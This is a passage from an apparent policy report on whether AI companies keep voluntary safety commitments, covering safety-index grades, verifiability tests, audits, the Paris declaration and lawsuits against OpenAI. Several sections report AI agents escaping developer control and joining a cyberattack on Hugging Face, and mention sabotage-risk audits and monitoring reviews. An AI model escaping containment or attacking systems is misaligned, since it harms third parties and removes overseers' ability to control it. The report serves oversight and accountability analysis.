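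Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, their scores were 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute gave these grades in the three domains closest to the codes' safety promises:

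| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- |
| xAI | D- | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

No company got more than a C+ for risk assessment, the domain that best matches the promise to work out what harm a system could do. OpenAI narrowly led this domain because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Its grade doesn't take into account that its models broke into Hugging Face in July, because the institute stopped collecting evidence shortly before then.

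The grades involve a lot of judgement. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that everyone thought a company was mediocre or that the panel was sharply divided. The overall grade also covers matters the codes barely mention, such as plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's. An F doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. DeepSeek, for example, could have failed the index without breaking the White House commitments or the original Seoul commitments, because it signed neither.

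The reviewers noted that the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, had not published a safety framework by June 2026, more than a year after the Seoul deadline. This is among the clearest failures in these studies. The reviewers also told Mistral, another original signatory, to publish a full framework.

xAI did publish a framework, but the reviewers found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. That connection was the main point of the Seoul promise. A company can therefore meet the requirement to publish and still leave out the part that would restrain it.

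According to the Future of Life Institute, even the companies with the best grades had weakened earlier pledges to pause development. A rating measures a company against the reviewers' standards at one moment, so a company can rank first while promising less than it used to.

### Is there any evidence on Canada's code?

No published study appears to examine whether signatories have kept Canada's code. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's analysis covers the code's wording, not signatories' compliance with it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) lists the signatories but doesn't appear to have published a report on what they have done.

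The nearest thing to evidence comes from two companies that signed both the Canadian code and the White House commitments. Cohere and IBM were among the Canadian code's 22 signatories in February 2024, according to *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024). The scoring notes by Wang and colleagues can therefore give a rough idea of how their public record compared with three of Canada's measures at the end of that year:

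| Canadian measure | Cohere | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Assess foreseeable harm, including from malicious use | Published tests for toxic language and bias, but none for severe risks such as weapons | Published safety tests, but no results on weapons |
| Give guidance on appropriate use | Published both suitable and unsuitable uses | Published both suitable and unsuitable uses |
| Carry out red-teaming | Took part in a public red-teaming event | Published red-teaming results, with little detail on how outsiders tested the model |

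Both companies seem to have kept at least the simplest form of the promise on guidance. IBM also appears to have kept the promise on red-teaming, since Canada's measure doesn't specify which risks to cover. Cohere may well have done more testing than it published, and the researchers didn't look for anything after 2024.

The first row is harder to judge. Neither company promised Canada that it would publish its assessment in full, so missing results on weapons don't show that either failed to consider weapons. A developer of a public system does promise to publish a description of how it identified and reduced risks. A researcher could check within weeks how many developers on the list have published one. Surprisingly, nobody seems to have done this in more than three years.

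That exercise would miss many of the 46 signatories. Managers don't promise to publish anything about their assessments, so a customer might not be able to tell whether a bank assessed its AI assistant thoroughly or not at all.

The G7's reporting scheme may provide some better information. Cohere, OpenText, Salesforce and TELUS have signed Canada's code, and the OECD listed all four among the organisations that had pledged to report under the new version of its framework. The OECD publishes the reports, and the questions cover many of the same topics as the Canadian code, though the answers won't prove that the companies followed it.

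## Can an outsider check that a safety commitment is kept?

The White House commitments came with no criteria for scoring companies, so Wang and colleagues had to write their own. They want future commitments to specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company has reached it. They also suggest that companies report publicly, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

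Their advice suggests four questions to ask about any promise:

1. Is it clear what the company has to do?
2. Is it clear how much is enough?
3. Does doing it leave a record?
4. Can someone outside the company get the record?

Outsiders can fully verify a promise only if all four answers are yes. A careful company can keep a promise even when every answer is no, but outsiders cannot know that it did. A promise can also pass easily because it requires very little, such as publishing a list of banned uses.

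### Testing the Canadian measures

The table applies the questions to Canada's three safety measures and to the more precise promise companies made at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks with thresholds by early 2025.

| Promise | Clear what to do? | Clear how much is enough? | Leaves a record? | Can outsiders get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: assess foreseeable harm | Partly, since there is no method | No, only "comprehensive" | Not necessarily | At most a description of the steps taken, from developers of public systems |
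| Canada: reduce the risks | No, safeguards are only an example | No, only "proportionate" | Not necessarily | As above |
| Canada: guide downstream companies | Yes | No | Yes, the guidance itself | Customers can, but the public may not |
| Seoul: publish a framework with thresholds | Yes | Mostly, since there is a deadline and a required topic | Yes | Yes, anyone can |

The first two measures are hard for an outsider to check, mainly because of their adjectives. It is very hard to prove that an assessment wasn't "comprehensive" or that a safeguard wasn't "proportionate" unless the company did nothing at all. Even then, an outsider would need a way to find that out.

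According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, one intended outcome of the code is that companies publish enough information for consumers to make informed decisions and for experts to evaluate how risks are handled. A statement that a developer "assessed misuse and introduced safeguards" falls short of that aim because it gives experts little to evaluate.

The guidance measure is easier to check. A bank that buys a model can see whether the developer sent any guidance and whether that guidance covers appropriate uses and existing safeguards, though the bank's own customers probably can't. Similarly, under the EU code, the AI Office gets the full report on a model, while the public gets a summary at most.

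The Seoul promise to publish a framework is the only one in the table that an outsider can check without access to the company, so reviewers could establish that Z.ai had no published framework more than a year after the deadline. But the more important promise in the same text, not to deploy a model whose severe risks the company can't keep below its threshold, is much harder to check. The company estimates the risk and keeps most of the evidence, so outsiders might learn of a breach only after something had gone wrong.

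### Rewriting a vague measure

Canada's second measure, on "proportionate measures to mitigate risks of harm", could pass the test if it read something like this:

> Before the developer gives anyone except its staff and testers access to a system, or to a version with new capabilities, it will write down the five most serious foreseeable misuses, its safeguards against each, and the lowest block rate for each at which it will release the system. Testers that the developer neither owns nor controls will make at least 200 attempts at each misuse. On the day of release, the developer will publish the misuses, the minimum rates, the results with their margins of error, and the testers' names. If a result is below the minimum, the developer will delay the release or publish its reasons for going ahead. For five years, it will show the full record to the Canadian AI Safety Institute on request.

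The first clause settles whether an "experimental" release counts. The rest requires the company to choose its standard before it knows the result, and gives outsiders something to compare the result with.

For example, the developer of the hypothetical voice app would have to publish its 93% minimum beside its test result and margin of error, so any reader could see that the true rate might be below 93%.

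The developer could still choose a minimum block rate of 50%, but it would have to do so publicly, and a bank or a journalist might ask why. A more serious problem is that a block rate is the wrong measure for some misuse. If one success could help someone build a weapon, the number of hours an expert needs to break the safeguards is more useful, and the commitment would have to allow for that measure.

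The new version is also far more expensive to follow. A thousand attempts by outside testers might be a minor cost for a large developer but a major one for a start-up. Some current signatories would presumably refuse to sign it. Whether that matters depends on what the government wants from the list, but the list seems more useful if outsiders can check the companies on it, even if it is shorter.

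### How strong is each kind of evidence?

Passing the fourth question only means that a record is available, and some records are much better evidence than others. Suppose the voice app's developer claims that its safeguards stop 95% of impersonation attempts. The table lists evidence for such a claim roughly from weakest to strongest, except for the last two rows, which depend on somebody speaking up or something going wrong.

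| Evidence | What it can establish | What the company could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | That the company made the claim, so others can hold it to account | How it got the number, or whether it tested at all |
| System card | The test method and results, as the company describes them | Tests that went badly, or differences between the tested version and the one on sale |
| Independent evaluation with limited access | That particular attacks work, or don't, on the public product | Internal test results, unreleased versions and how staff respond to warnings |
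| Government testing | Dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, sometimes before release | Poor practices outside the model, and from the public, any results that nobody publishes |
| Audit with deep access | Whether internal records support the claim and staff followed the company's rules | A deliberate deception, at the levels of audit possible today |
| Whistleblower | That people inside knew of a problem | Anything the whistleblower didn't see |
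| Incident record | That the safeguards failed in real use | Failures that nobody noticed or reported |

Mentioning outside testers often doesn't make a system card stronger evidence, though it should. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the state of outside assessment in December 2025 and found that some cards refer to evaluators without naming them. A reader can't ask an unnamed evaluator whether the company left out the worst findings.

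Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer, which is better for disproving a claim than for confirming one. If a researcher uses a free account to copy a senator's voice, the claim that the app blocks all public figures is false. But 500 failed attempts would not confirm the claim, because her attacks may have been weak.

An outside tester may also worry that the company will sue her for testing its model. Wang and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found company policies on such testing unclear and uneven, and who argued that these policies discourage outsiders from reporting problems. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", legal protection for testers who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. This would burden companies very little and would improve the kind of independent evidence that is easiest to gather.

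Government testers can sometimes investigate more deeply. Brundage and colleagues report that, in a few cases, government institutes have examined a model's written reasoning and the company's internal documents. British and American testers have also found problems before release that developers then fixed. But companies take part voluntarily. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues could find only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, with agreements that gave the American institute direct access to their models for risk assessments. A government that hopes to attract AI investment may also be reluctant to embarrass the companies investing.

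Whistleblowers can reveal what no test of a model would find, such as an argument among staff. The public knows that some OpenAI employees wanted to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker because the Wall Street Journal reported it, presumably with help from insiders. But outsiders can't count on a whistleblower coming forward, and one person's account may be incomplete or biased by a grievance.

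Incident records are the only evidence here about harm that has happened. Under Canada's code, developers keep these records in their own databases, and no measure gives outsiders a right to see them. Pressure to open such records is growing. After several serious cybersecurity incidents, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined 400 scientists in an open letter calling for AI breaches to be made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

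More openness would at first make incident counts harder to interpret. A company that publishes 50 incidents may be more dangerous than one that publishes five, or it may just be better at finding them. An empty record is the hardest to interpret, because a company that doesn't look for incidents will usually have none to report.

### What an audit could add

An audit is the most promising way to check claims that depend on internal records. Brundage and colleagues, a group of nearly 50 researchers, define a frontier AI audit as one in which auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards, including the company's own policies. Both tasks require deep and secure access to information that isn't public. Several of the researchers work for organisations that would probably do such audits, so they aren't neutral about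 the need for them, but their account of the present gaps is detailed and fairly critical of their own field.

Depending on the kind of audit, auditors might examine a model's inner workings, the training process, the allocation of computing power and the minutes of safety meetings, and interview staff. For the voice app, they could read the original test logs. They might discover things no one could learn from the system card, such as that the developer had run 400 attempts and reported only the better half, or that the safeguards in the test were stricter than those in the version on sale.

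"Audit" can also mean something much weaker, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. Auditors still depend heavily on what the company gives them and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a look at risks across the whole company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
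- **Levels 3 and 4** aren't feasible yet, for both technical and organisational reasons. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out a serious deception by the company.

METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models has been cited as one of the first audits at level 1. So even the best audits at the start of 2026 relied a good deal on the company's honesty.

Canada's code needs this kind of distinction. It commits developers of public systems to third-party audits before release but doesn't specify what the auditor should see. A developer could pay a consultancy to read its policies for an afternoon and describe that as an audit. Judged by the four questions, the measure clearly states what developers should do but not how much is enough, and it gives outsiders no right to read the result.

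Audits, like impact assessments, go out of date when a model changes. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to list the assumptions its conclusions depend on, and the conclusions to lapse when an assumption stops being true. If the voice app's auditors assumed that it handled only recorded sound, their approval would end on the day the developer added live video. This rule seems one of the most useful ideas in the proposal, because without it a company could advertise an old audit for years.

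### Who pays the auditor?

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when an auditor earns most of its income from a few large clients. The problem could be worse in AI because only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an auditor that loses one client may lose a fifth of the market.

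Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also propose standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for the friendliest terms, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The other measures may not be enough if auditors are still paid the same way, since financial auditing already has a good deal of supervision and still struggles with conflicts of interest.

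By September 2026, leading developers were themselves calling for independent evaluators to work inside their companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed this and set out what it would take to make the arrangement credible:

- The developer doesn't own or govern the evaluators' organisation, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings.
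- Several organisations take part, and they can publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings and evidence, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details.
- The company can't punish them for an unflattering conclusion, for instance with a lawsuit, and their funding doesn't depend on pleasing it.
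- They get the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions to protect customers' data.

The condition on publishing matters most to outsiders, because an evaluator who has perfect access but no right to publish is of little use to the public. At the end of 2025, evaluators typically worked under confidential, one-off contracts, and developers could influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and whether it was published.

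The AI Evaluator Forum points to early adoption of AEF-1, a standard that sets out terms of this kind, but acknowledges that much more work is needed. There is some evidence that access makes a difference. In METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, outsiders with deep access found gaps that did not appear in public documents.

Audits of this kind would cover few of Canada's 46 signatories. Brundage and colleagues propose them for frontier developers that keep their models' weights private. The proposal leaves out companies that only use other companies' models, and it applies only partly to open-weight models. Brundage and colleagues also argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited too. A bank could therefore open all its records to an auditor and still be unable to show that its AI assistant is safe. Frontier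 developers can also decline an audit unless a law requires one.

### The Paris declaration

The newest of the voluntary texts contains more about outside checking than any earlier one. This declaration came out of a meeting on the safety of advanced AI that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted for about 50 people on 9 November 2026. The fullest public copy is the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

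Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments, researchers and developers agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could include test methods and results. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

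The standard format could be the most valuable part, because two developers can test for the same danger in different ways and publish numbers that nobody can compare. But the declaration sets no deadline for the format or the repository, and it doesn't define "sensitive". The phrase "known risks" is also weak, because a company that avoids a difficult test doesn't know the result and has nothing to disclose.

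The promise to support independent evaluation is more heavily qualified than any other. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and even then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that currently gives outsiders three days with a model could keep this promise without giving them more time.

Elsewhere, the signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to accept oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. This commitment is much firmer, but it can only take effect in countries that have such standards.

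### Which version did they sign?

Official copies of the Paris Call differ on whether verification is among the areas that urgently need results. The Government of the Netherlands' copy lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The copy on the Prime Minister of Canada's website leaves out only verification, while the host's copy, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes it. The Canadian page seems to have gone up about an hour before the French one, so the most likely explanation is that Ottawa published a slightly older draft.

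The lists of signatories differ too:

| | Canadian posting, 9 November | Dutch posting, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | Ten, including Sakana AI | Nine, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

According to the Canadian page, the declaration is open to new endorsements, which probably accounts for the extra countries. The page doesn't explain why Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is missing from the list that includes Japan. These differences are probably clerical, but anyone holding a signatory to the declaration must first establish who signed and what the text was. A single dated copy with a list of changes would have solved this.

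### Does the declaration have teeth?

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports criticism of the declaration from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, and notes that the declaration contains no shared risk limits. With a shared limit, every signatory would agree to stop at the same level of danger, for example when a model lets an amateur attack a power grid. Under the Paris text, an independent evaluator could publish evidence that a model is this dangerous, and the developer could still release the model without clearly breaking a promise.

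CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* calls for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which writes nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors. The new body would set common red lines for AI and check that countries and companies respected them. CeSIA expects voluntary principles to be neglected, circumvented or ignored.

CeSIA accepts that the comparison with nuclear energy is imperfect. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a developer can copy a model's weights in secret. This difference mostly affects how inspectors would work and doesn't justify letting each company set its own limits.

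Macron argues for the declaration by saying that AI is advancing quickly, the risks to collective security are real, and everyone involved has to act together. He says the meeting produced commitments on independent and public evaluation, sharing alerts after serious incidents, and developers' responsibility for their models. The declaration also states that no country or company can manage these risks alone.

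The supporters' best argument may be that common tests have to come before a shared limit, because the limit is meaningless if each company measures danger in its own way. The Canadian posting also lists SaferAI as a supporter, which carries some weight. SaferAI has given every major developer's safety framework a poor mark, so it knows how weak the present commitments are and apparently still thought this one worth having.

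Who didn't sign matters as much as the wording. Stanciuc reports that Google, Meta, China and the United States didn't, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Common tests that leave out Google and Meta won't be widely used.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. This appears to be the "Call for Control" that the Paris declaration cites as groundwork. The declaration, which companies also signed, came seven weeks later and calls only for evaluation "where appropriate". CeSIA is right that it lacks limits, and its supporters are right that common measurements would help. The declaration will have been worth signing if, in a year, the repository exists and includes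 results that some companies would have preferred not to publish.

### How much should stay secret?

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything an outsider might want. The most obvious is that some findings would show people how to misuse the model. If testers discover a phrase that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, nobody should publish it while it still works. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how they think an attack with biological or chemical weapons might unfold, and they regard much of this secrecy as legitimate.

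As with an impact assessment, a company can usually publish the result of a safeguard test and keep the method of attack private. Criminals can use the result alone to choose which model to try first, but they could also find the weakest model by experimenting. A hospital choosing a supplier has little time to experiment, so it depends more on the published result. If a weakness is easy to exploit, the company can reasonably delay publication for a short time while it fixes the problem.

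Security is a stronger reason to withhold information about the company's own defences, such as how it protects model weights. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason, at least for withholding safety results. A rival might learn a lot from a description of how a company trained its model, but almost nothing useful from the number of failed misuse tests.

Giving evaluators confidential access answers many of these objections. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security experts they hire to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest using the same methods, such as letting only some members of an audit team read certain documents, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might summarize material too sensitive even for that. The board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full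 report, while the public would get a shorter version.

However, the public then has to trust the auditor instead of the company. It also has to trust the process for removing sensitive details, which is the easiest place to hide an embarrassing result. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow removals only to protect a few interests, including intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Intellectual property is a broad category, and a lawyer could probably argue that it covers a bad test score. It would help if evaluators marked every removal and gave the reason for it, so that readers could at least see how much was missing.

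Secrecy will probably become a bigger problem as models improve. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to keep some dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers, so the public can't test them at all. Google's limited release of Gemini 4 Argon was a mild case of this. The more a company restricts access for safety, the more outsiders have to rely on what it lets evaluators see and publish.

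## What happens when a commitment is broken or withdrawn?

The Canadian, G7, White House and Seoul voluntary codes themselves set no fines or other penalties for a company that breaks a commitment, and they give no official the power to make it comply.

Canada's code doesn't have a complaints procedure either. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada doesn't tell the public where to report a signatory that has ignored the measures, and the code sets no grounds for removing a company from the list. The department runs the web page, so it could presumably delete a name, but there's no sign that it ever has. All 46 names are still on the list, so apparently no signatory has withdrawn.

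### The law that was supposed to follow

The Canadian government expected penalties to come from a law. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada planned to regulate general-purpose systems under the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and expected the regulations to cover much the same issues as the code. For the most serious offences, the bill allowed fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

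The government introduced the bill in 2022 as part of the larger Bill C-27, which passed second reading in the House of Commons in April 2023. Bill C-27 died when Parliament closed its session ahead of the 2025 election. MLT Aikins explains that a new Parliament would need a new bill to pass such a law.

The government doesn't appear to have introduced a replacement. Its national strategy of June 2026 relies on the Canadian AI Safety Institute and a certification programme. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, has emphasised work with other countries, saying in September that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*).

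*BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting* (Omid, 2026) reports that Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, has called for strong national safeguards and asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to create a "pathway to human accountability for AI's actions". After Canada joined the Paris declaration in November, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* (Global News, 2026) quoted a critic's advice to anyone wondering how well voluntary standards work: "Go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge".

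### When a promise counts as deception

The code leaves existing laws in place, and some of them apply to voluntary promises, most clearly consumer protection law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has used this power for more than 20 years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Canada's Competition Act similarly bans false or misleading claims that promote a product or business.

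Such a claim doesn't have to appear in an advertisement. In 2002 the Supreme Court of California let a lawsuit against Nike go ahead over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike had made some of them in press releases and letters to universities, but the court held that they could still count as commercial speech. The two sides later settled, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

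It is less settled how these laws apply to an AI safety code. Suppose the company behind the invented voice app advertises that its safeguards stop 95% of impersonation attempts, but has never tested them. A regulator would have a strong case because that is a false statement of fact. If the company has only signed a promise to take "proportionate measures", its lawyers can argue that the phrase is too vague to mislead anyone, or that customers never relied on it.

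So the vaguest commitments are the safest to break. This gives signatories an unfortunate incentive to make vague commitments, which may partly explain how the codes are worded.

Withdrawing a promise is usually safer for a company than breaking it. A company that changes its plans hasn't lied if it meant what it said at the time and stops repeating it afterwards. A company that stops its tests without saying so and leaves the promise on its website is in a much worse position than one that announces the change.

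### Negligence, contracts and investors

In a negligence case, many courts let a claimant show that a company broke its own safety rules, but breaking them doesn't by itself prove negligence. If it did, companies would have a good reason not to adopt rules stricter than the law requires.

The claimant also has to show that the company owed a duty of care to the person who was hurt. This is hard when a user, rather than the company, caused the harm. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a psychotherapist may have to protect someone whom a patient threatens to attack. It is still disputed whether an AI developer is in a similar position, since it is not the user's therapist but may have read the user's threats.

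Another argument for liability fits voluntary promises well. American courts can hold someone liable for taking on a protective task and doing it carelessly, if the carelessness increased the danger or others relied on the task being done. A developer that tells the public it watches for violent users has arguably taken on such a task, but a claimant would still need to show that somebody relied on the promise or was worse off because of it.

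Customers can avoid many of these problems by writing a promise into a contract. If a bank's contract requires its supplier to report new weaknesses within three days and the supplier doesn't, the bank can sue without proving deception or carelessness. But the public can't enforce that contract, and small customers rarely get to negotiate one.

Separate laws protect investors from being misled. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a total of $400,000 over exaggerated claims about their use of AI. A company that misled shareholders about its safety testing could face similar penalties. Customers and investors might also punish a company for simply breaking a safety promise, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

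### British Columbia against OpenAI

Two governments sued OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, and both cases concern safety assurances as well as harm. British Columbia filed the first case on 21 September in federal court in San Francisco, over the company's failure to warn police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

The province accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). It makes these allegations about safeguards and promises:

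- OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police, and the company's leaders overruled them. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province argues in the filing, which Weichel quotes.
- OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe and said it protected minors and the public, but the protections were "inadequate and unenforced".
- ChatGPT had a record of validating users in crisis and of producing content that OpenAI's rules prohibited.
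- Altman promised reforms after the shooting and didn't deliver them.

British Columbia wants a court order changing how OpenAI detects and responds to threats of violence, as well as money for emergency and recovery costs, including a new school.

In a brief public answer, OpenAI called the shooting "an unspeakable tragedy" and said that it remained committed to working with governments and police. Victims and their families have filed related suits. The first seven, Michigan Public (2026) reported in April, also combine a claim of negligence with a claim that ChatGPT was a defective product. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims and argued that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. Sharma sued in California because OpenAI decided in the United States not to call the police.

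The province's main argument, that OpenAI knew enough to act and didn't, doesn't depend on any voluntary commitment by the company. OpenAI's assurances help the province by making the company look careless, but the province still has to show that a call would probably have prevented the attack, which may be the hardest part of the case.

### California against OpenAI

California's suit depends much more directly on what OpenAI said. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November over the July cyberattack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents took part.

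The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It claims that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. It also alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its models for experiments and, in the weeks before an attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

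The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is close to the language of Canada's safety principle. The argument is good, because a developer that tests a model's hacking skills can foresee that the model might hack something.

California also alleges that OpenAI has hidden the scale of the problem. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also claims OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

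One of the two legal claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights that a whole community shares. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a false statement, so the state could bring it against a company that had never made a safety promise.

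California wants court orders to stop the practices, restitution, the surrender of any profits from them, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If it were each of 80 incidents, the penalty would be only $400,000:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If a court counted each misleading statement as a separate violation, the total penalty could be very large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

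OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July, including independent reports and stronger safeguards. Those steps may reduce the danger of another attack, but they don't answer the claim that OpenAI's earlier statements were misleading. Pointing to competitors with the same problem is also a weak defence if OpenAI told the public its own was under control.

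At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued first, in June, and its Attorney General accuses the company of falsely assuring users that its product was safe, so courts will consider the deception argument in several cases. Judges have not yet ruled on these allegations.

### From promise to duty

Lawmakers have turned some voluntary promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework much like those from the Seoul summit. Each developer still writes most of its framework, but violating it can now be illegal.

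New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's AI Act already imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and its code is one way for them to show compliance.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety duty | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks | Publish and follow a similar framework | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
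| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which the code turns into two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for a first violation in New York. For such a company, the bad publicity from a New York fine would probably matter more than the money.

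Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is similar to the other two laws. But it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Canada's code has included a third-party audit since 2023, but signatories can skip it without breaking the law.

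In Europe, a developer that leaves the code must still comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show its compliance in some other way. The European Commission gained the power to fine general-purpose AI developers in August 2026, a year after their duties took effect.

A framework can remain ambiguous even when the law requires a company to follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. A company accused of breaking its own framework can apparently benefit from having worded it unclearly.

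### What the laws leave out

The American laws concern catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its reporting duty mostly covers incidents in which people are hurt or a catastrophic risk becomes real. The Hugging Face attack may not have qualified, since it injured nobody. That could be one reason the first page of California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute instead of SB 53.

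Much of Canada's safety principle therefore remains voluntary:

- **Everyday misuse.** The invented voice app helps fraudsters take $100,000 a month from 20 people. Its developer has no duty under the three state laws to assess that risk or reduce it, and the harm is probably too small to be systemic in Europe.
- **Smaller developers.** A company with modest revenue can release a dangerous tool without a framework.
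- **Managers.** The state laws are for developers. A bank that runs an assistant on someone else's model doesn't have to assess it under any of them.
- **Guidance for downstream companies.** The EU requires developers to give technical documentation to businesses that build on their models. The state laws require developers to publish some information about their models, which is less useful to a bank that needs to know which fraud checks to add.

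Other laws cover particular harms. Fraud is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses, and Minnesota has banned AI tools that undress people in photographs. A federal appeals court has paused enforcement of that ban while xAI appeals, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

None of the new foreign laws binds a company for what it does only in Canada. Canadians benefit indirectly when a multinational publishes one framework for everyone, but they have no equivalent of California Attorney General Rob Bonta to enforce it for them.

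### Companies that changed their own promises

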